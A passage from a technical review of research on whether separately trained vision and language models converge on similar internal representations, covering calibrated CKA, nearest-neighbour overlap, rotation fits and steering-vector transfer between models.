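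Searching over layers also inflates scores. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 80-layer models give 6,400, and the highest of 6,400 chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of 144.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by running the whole procedure, layer search included, on many random shuffles of the pairs. They find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed and rescale the real score:

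calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Negative results become 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis in their title, which predicts that models grow more alike as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of models, giving 1,024 images to the vision model in each pair and the matching captions to the language model. The correlation between raw CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, but it dropped to 0.45 after calibration. For a score based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

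Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration can erase a real trend. A layer whose vectors spread over many directions gets a high score by chance. When the procedure searches over layers, τ ends up near the highest chance score of any layer, even if the real match is strongest at a different layer. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration flattens or reverses the trend. In four families of language models, they correlated model size with CKA at the best layer.

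| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, though their results are also fragile. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. For BLOOMZ, omitting a step that clips extreme values changed the middle-layer trend from 0.70 to −1.00. The trend in nearest-neighbour overlap also flipped, from 0.84 to −0.92, so even local agreement is less settled than Gröger and colleagues' result suggests.

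Raw overlap scores also depend on the number of test items. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a test set from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times.

None of this weakens the cross-language result much. Zhou and colleagues compared the models' final layers without searching for the best pair of layers. If τ is near their average shuffled score of 0.17, their matched score of 0.78 falls to about 0.73 after calibration.

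### Agreement between untrained models

A shuffling test can't rule out agreement that comes from the inputs. Two networks with random weights may both give similar hidden states to prompts that share many words, so their geometry can match before any training.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. CKA averaged 0.864 between untrained versions of the models and 0.612 between the trained ones. They conclude that the shared transformer design makes models similar at the start and that training makes them less similar. The CKA figures are hard to interpret because every model has more dimensions than there were problems, which raises the score expected by chance. However, nearest-neighbour overlap, which the number of dimensions hardly affects, was also higher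 for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435).

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports the opposite for self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled data. The trained encoders align 30 to 100 times as well as randomly initialised ones. Wu and colleagues' BERT models also scored well above networks with random weights. The random-network baseline evidently varies with the kind of model and the inputs, so each study needs to measure its own.

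For separately trained models of different languages, the untrained score should be lower than Usama and Chang's, because an English sentence and its German translation share few tokens and the models have separate vocabularies. Sentence length, digits and names would still match, so the score need not be zero.

Architecture may also affect what trained models share. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read text in one direction had higher CKA with one another than with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. Nearest-neighbour overlap didn't separate FLAN-T5 from the other three. The paper tentatively attributes the similarity among most of its models to shared training statistics, but its data can't rule out the alternative.

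### Why a rotation is not guaranteed

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that two language models can give exactly the same probabilities for every next word and still have hidden states that differ by more than a rotation. Their theorem covers models, including GPT-2 and BERT, that give an output *y* a probability proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)), where *f*(*x*) is the last hidden state for the text *x* and *g*(*y*) is a vector for the candidate word.

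1. For any two words *a* and *b*, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)). The two models agree on the probabilities, so this number is the same in both.
2. In *D* dimensions, choose *D* pairs of words whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model. Make these differences the columns of two matrices, *L*₁ and *L*₂. Then *L*₁ᵀ*f*₁(*x*) = *L*₂ᵀ*f*₂(*x*).
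3. Both matrices have inverses, so *f*₁(*x*) = (*L*₂*L*₁⁻¹)ᵀ*f*₂(*x*). The matrix in brackets is the same for every text.

The hidden states therefore match up to an invertible linear map, which need not be a rotation. Skip-gram's word vectors have the same freedom.

In practice the theorem guarantees even less, because it covers only the last hidden state and assumes identical predictions, which real models never make. An English model and a German one don't even share an output vocabulary. If a rotation aligns their representations well, the prediction objective alone can't explain the fit.

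One possible reason for a good rotation between two models is that they share a training procedure. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and rebuild it, and trained pairs of them on separate samples. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size agreed on distances within the tolerance set in advance. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples. Weight decay penalises stretched solutions, so every run reaches the same one. Larger image networks followed the theory less closely. All 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images without weight decay agreed on nearest neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted they wouldn't. A shared training procedure can therefore contribute to a good rotation, but it doesn't fully explain one.

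Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point to normalisation as the reason that the angles within a model are a real property of its computation. Most language models divide each hidden state by its overall length before the next layer reads it. The next layer can undo a rotation of the hidden states, but it can't fully undo a stretch, because stretching changes the lengths of different states by different amounts. Normalisation doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles, and their proposed explanation, that models converge on a common world, is only a conjecture.

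### How much steering a rotation carries over

Murphy and Brostow also measured how well a rotation preserves a vector's effect on a model. For each word, they found the direction in a hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. Adding this vector to the hidden states steers the model towards the word, but it also affects other words. For example, steering towards *dog* should increase the model's tendency to produce *puppy* more than *carburetor*.

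They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words. Then they rotated the vectors of 300 other words into the second model and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 further words changed. They correlated these changes with the changes produced by the second model's own vectors for the same 300 words. They repeated the test on 56 ordered pairs of models from different families and did similar tests with image models.

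| Test | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, late layers (rank correlation of side effects) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Language model to image generator (images showing the new object) | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier (rise in the class score) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model (rise in the word's score) | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

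The rotation scores 83% to 92% as high as the best linear map in these tests, and 81% as high in a second test of the image generator with new object classes. Between language models, rotations fitted on shuffled words had a correlation of zero or below. Most of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map for language models comes from stretching along the models' own axes, since allowing only that kind of stretching nearly closed it.

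The percentages make the transfer sound more effective than it is. For the image classifiers, even the best linear map achieves only about a quarter of the effect of the receiver's own vector, and the rotation achieves slightly less. A rotation can carry over most of what a linear map can, but most of the steering effect may still not transfer.

### One world or similar texts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that large models trained on either images or text come to represent the reality behind both. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things, with images and texts as the shadows. The paper's argument is close to the theory of word embeddings and assumes an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and each medium records every event in exactly one way, with no two events recorded alike.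 Two words then co-occur exactly as often as the images of the same events do, so words and images have the same PMI table. Some contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs that occur together from random ones, end up with dot products equal to PMI plus a constant. A text model and an image model of this kind would therefore have the same geometry.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better also share more nearest neighbours with vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance is about 0.01 in their set-up, so the models agree more than chance would produce, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a substantial difference.

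Actual languages break the one-to-one assumption. The Spanish *dedo*, for example, means both "finger" and "toe". For such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models align only to the extent that their inputs share information.

The rival explanation is that models align because their training data have similar statistics. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of language models on Shakespeare or on simple children's stories, and varied how much of the text each pair shared, from none to all. CKA rose steadily with the overlap, even when measured on Wikipedia text that neither model had seen. They also gave two image classifiers the same pictures but labelled them by shape, digit or colour. CKA rose as the labels had more in common, so the task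 matters as well as the data. The models were small, and the two in each pair had the same architecture.

Even when their training sets had no overlap, both of Li and colleagues' language models learned from the same author or the same kind of story. Two corpora can share no documents and still have nearly the same co-occurrence statistics, as two random halves of Wikipedia would. This makes it hard to tell whether the linear structure comes from the language or the training corpus, since both explanations predict a good fit between such models.

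Two models' representations could align because their training texts share statistics or because both models are recovering the same world. These explanations predict different results when the texts differ in content. Suppose one model learns from cookery and sports pages and another from legal and medical ones, and we compare them on everyday words. If shared statistics cause the alignment, the mismatch between the models should persist however much more text of the same kinds each gets. If the models are recovering one world, the mismatch should shrink as they grow and their texts become richer. This second hypothesis is hard to refute, though, because it assumes sufficiently informative data. A defender could always attribute a lasting mismatch to texts that leave too much out.

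Large models can't provide a clean comparison because their training data overlap. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and it treats separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question. When Murphy and Brostow removed what PMI and GloVe vectors could explain from their language models' geometry, CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. The shared geometry therefore reflects more than word-level co-occurrence, but the models could have learned longer patterns from the same web pages.

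The best evidence for a cause outside text comes from Murphy and Brostow's image classifiers, which were trained without text. Steering transferred in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. But people chose the classifiers' 1,000 categories and labelled the pictures, so the shared structure may partly reflect how people sort things. Two-thirds of the increase in scores also went to related categories, so the vector for one breed of dog mostly raised the scores of dogs in general.

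Zhou and colleagues found that the fit between models of different languages worsens as the languages differ more in syntax. Facts about the world don't depend on word order, so they wouldn't explain this pattern on their own, though differences in subject matter might.

Researchers also dispute what the models would be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align across media but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It objects that Huh and colleagues' target is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This seems to be partly a problem of wording, since Huh and colleagues' PMI table is a concrete candidate for the target. That training recovers anything like this table is a further assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026)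 points out that most alignment methods implicitly assume that learning inverts the process that generated the data.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose more specifically that every model represents a thing as a sum of vectors for its attributes, much like the word attributes in Korchinski and colleagues' model. *King* has the same attributes in every model, but their weights and the added noise differ between models. Things with many attributes in common would then be close together in every model, while longer distances would depend on the weights. This would explain why local agreement can hold without global agreement. To test this, they extracted attribute-like features from text and image models, and these features often aligned better than the original vectors.

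They also found that language models and text embedding models agree more on common English words than on rare ones. The disagreement is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling noise would be. So the corpus affects the fit even if the attributes come from the world.

### Geometric match, decodability and use

Two models can arrange the same inputs in the same way but use that arrangement differently. A simple classifier might also recover a fact from their hidden states that neither model uses.

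Usama and Chang tried to separate these possibilities. They trained a linear classifier on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to another model, where it was right 66% of the time. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed 1.5% of answers on the problems that all 14 models had solved and 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten had solved. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

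The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found very little signal, and removing that signal should change very little. Only five problems were solved by every model. Usama and Chang's layer comparison is more informative. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a classifier could detect whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. Models may therefore take in a question similarly but process it differently.

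Murphy and Brostow found a similar split in vision models trained without labels or text. The models' hidden states align with those of language models, but the directions that steer their outputs don't. Comparing the hidden states alone would not have shown this difference.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why geometry can't determine what a state represents. Suppose a state is active whenever a dog is in view, and sometimes for a horse in poor light. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs and badly lit horses and is always right. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the state. Two models with matching geometry could both have this ambiguous state, so the match doesn't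 establish what it represents.

Changing a state and observing the output tests more directly than an alignment whether a model uses the information in that state. In Zhou and colleagues' patching test, the German model used the rotated English state as information about a country.

Models trained on several languages at once can encode the same information along the same directions in two languages, which is a stronger property than matching after a rotation. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes models with this property, so a classifier trained on one language works on the other without refitting. CKA can't detect shared directions because rotating one language's vectors doesn't change the score. Nothing makes separately trained models use the same directions, and fitting a rotation afterwards can't show that they do.

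### What a rotation misses

A rotation can't match a relation that one model stores along a straight line and another along a curve. Shi and colleagues prove that two common contrastive objectives differ in a similar way in an idealised model. If one gives two items a squared distance of *D*, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)), where *t* is a training setting. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Every item keeps its nearest neighbours, but no rotation or rescaling turns one set of distances into the other. But the effect was tiny in 136 pairs of trained vision and language models, where a curved fit between distances explained a median of about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit explained.

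A more serious problem is that high-variance directions can hide mismatches in low-variance ones. If two 100-dimensional spaces share one direction and are unrelated in the other 99, and the shared direction has 100 times the variance of each of the others, their CKA is 0.99. Yet about half of each space's variance lies in the unrelated directions, and the best rotation leaves a residual almost as long as the target vectors. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes, CKA doesn't identify which features two models share.

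A rotation is also unreliable for directions that its fitting words don't cover. Murphy and Brostow fitted the maps between language models and image classifiers on fewer than 600 class names, so each map covers fewer than 600 directions and discards the rest, in spaces that often have thousands. Their held-out words test whether the map works for new words of the same kind, but not for other kinds. All the words in their language-model tests are single tokens with more than three letters and an entry in the WordNet dictionary. This excludes function words such as *the* and *of*, where differences in grammar between languages would be easiest to find.
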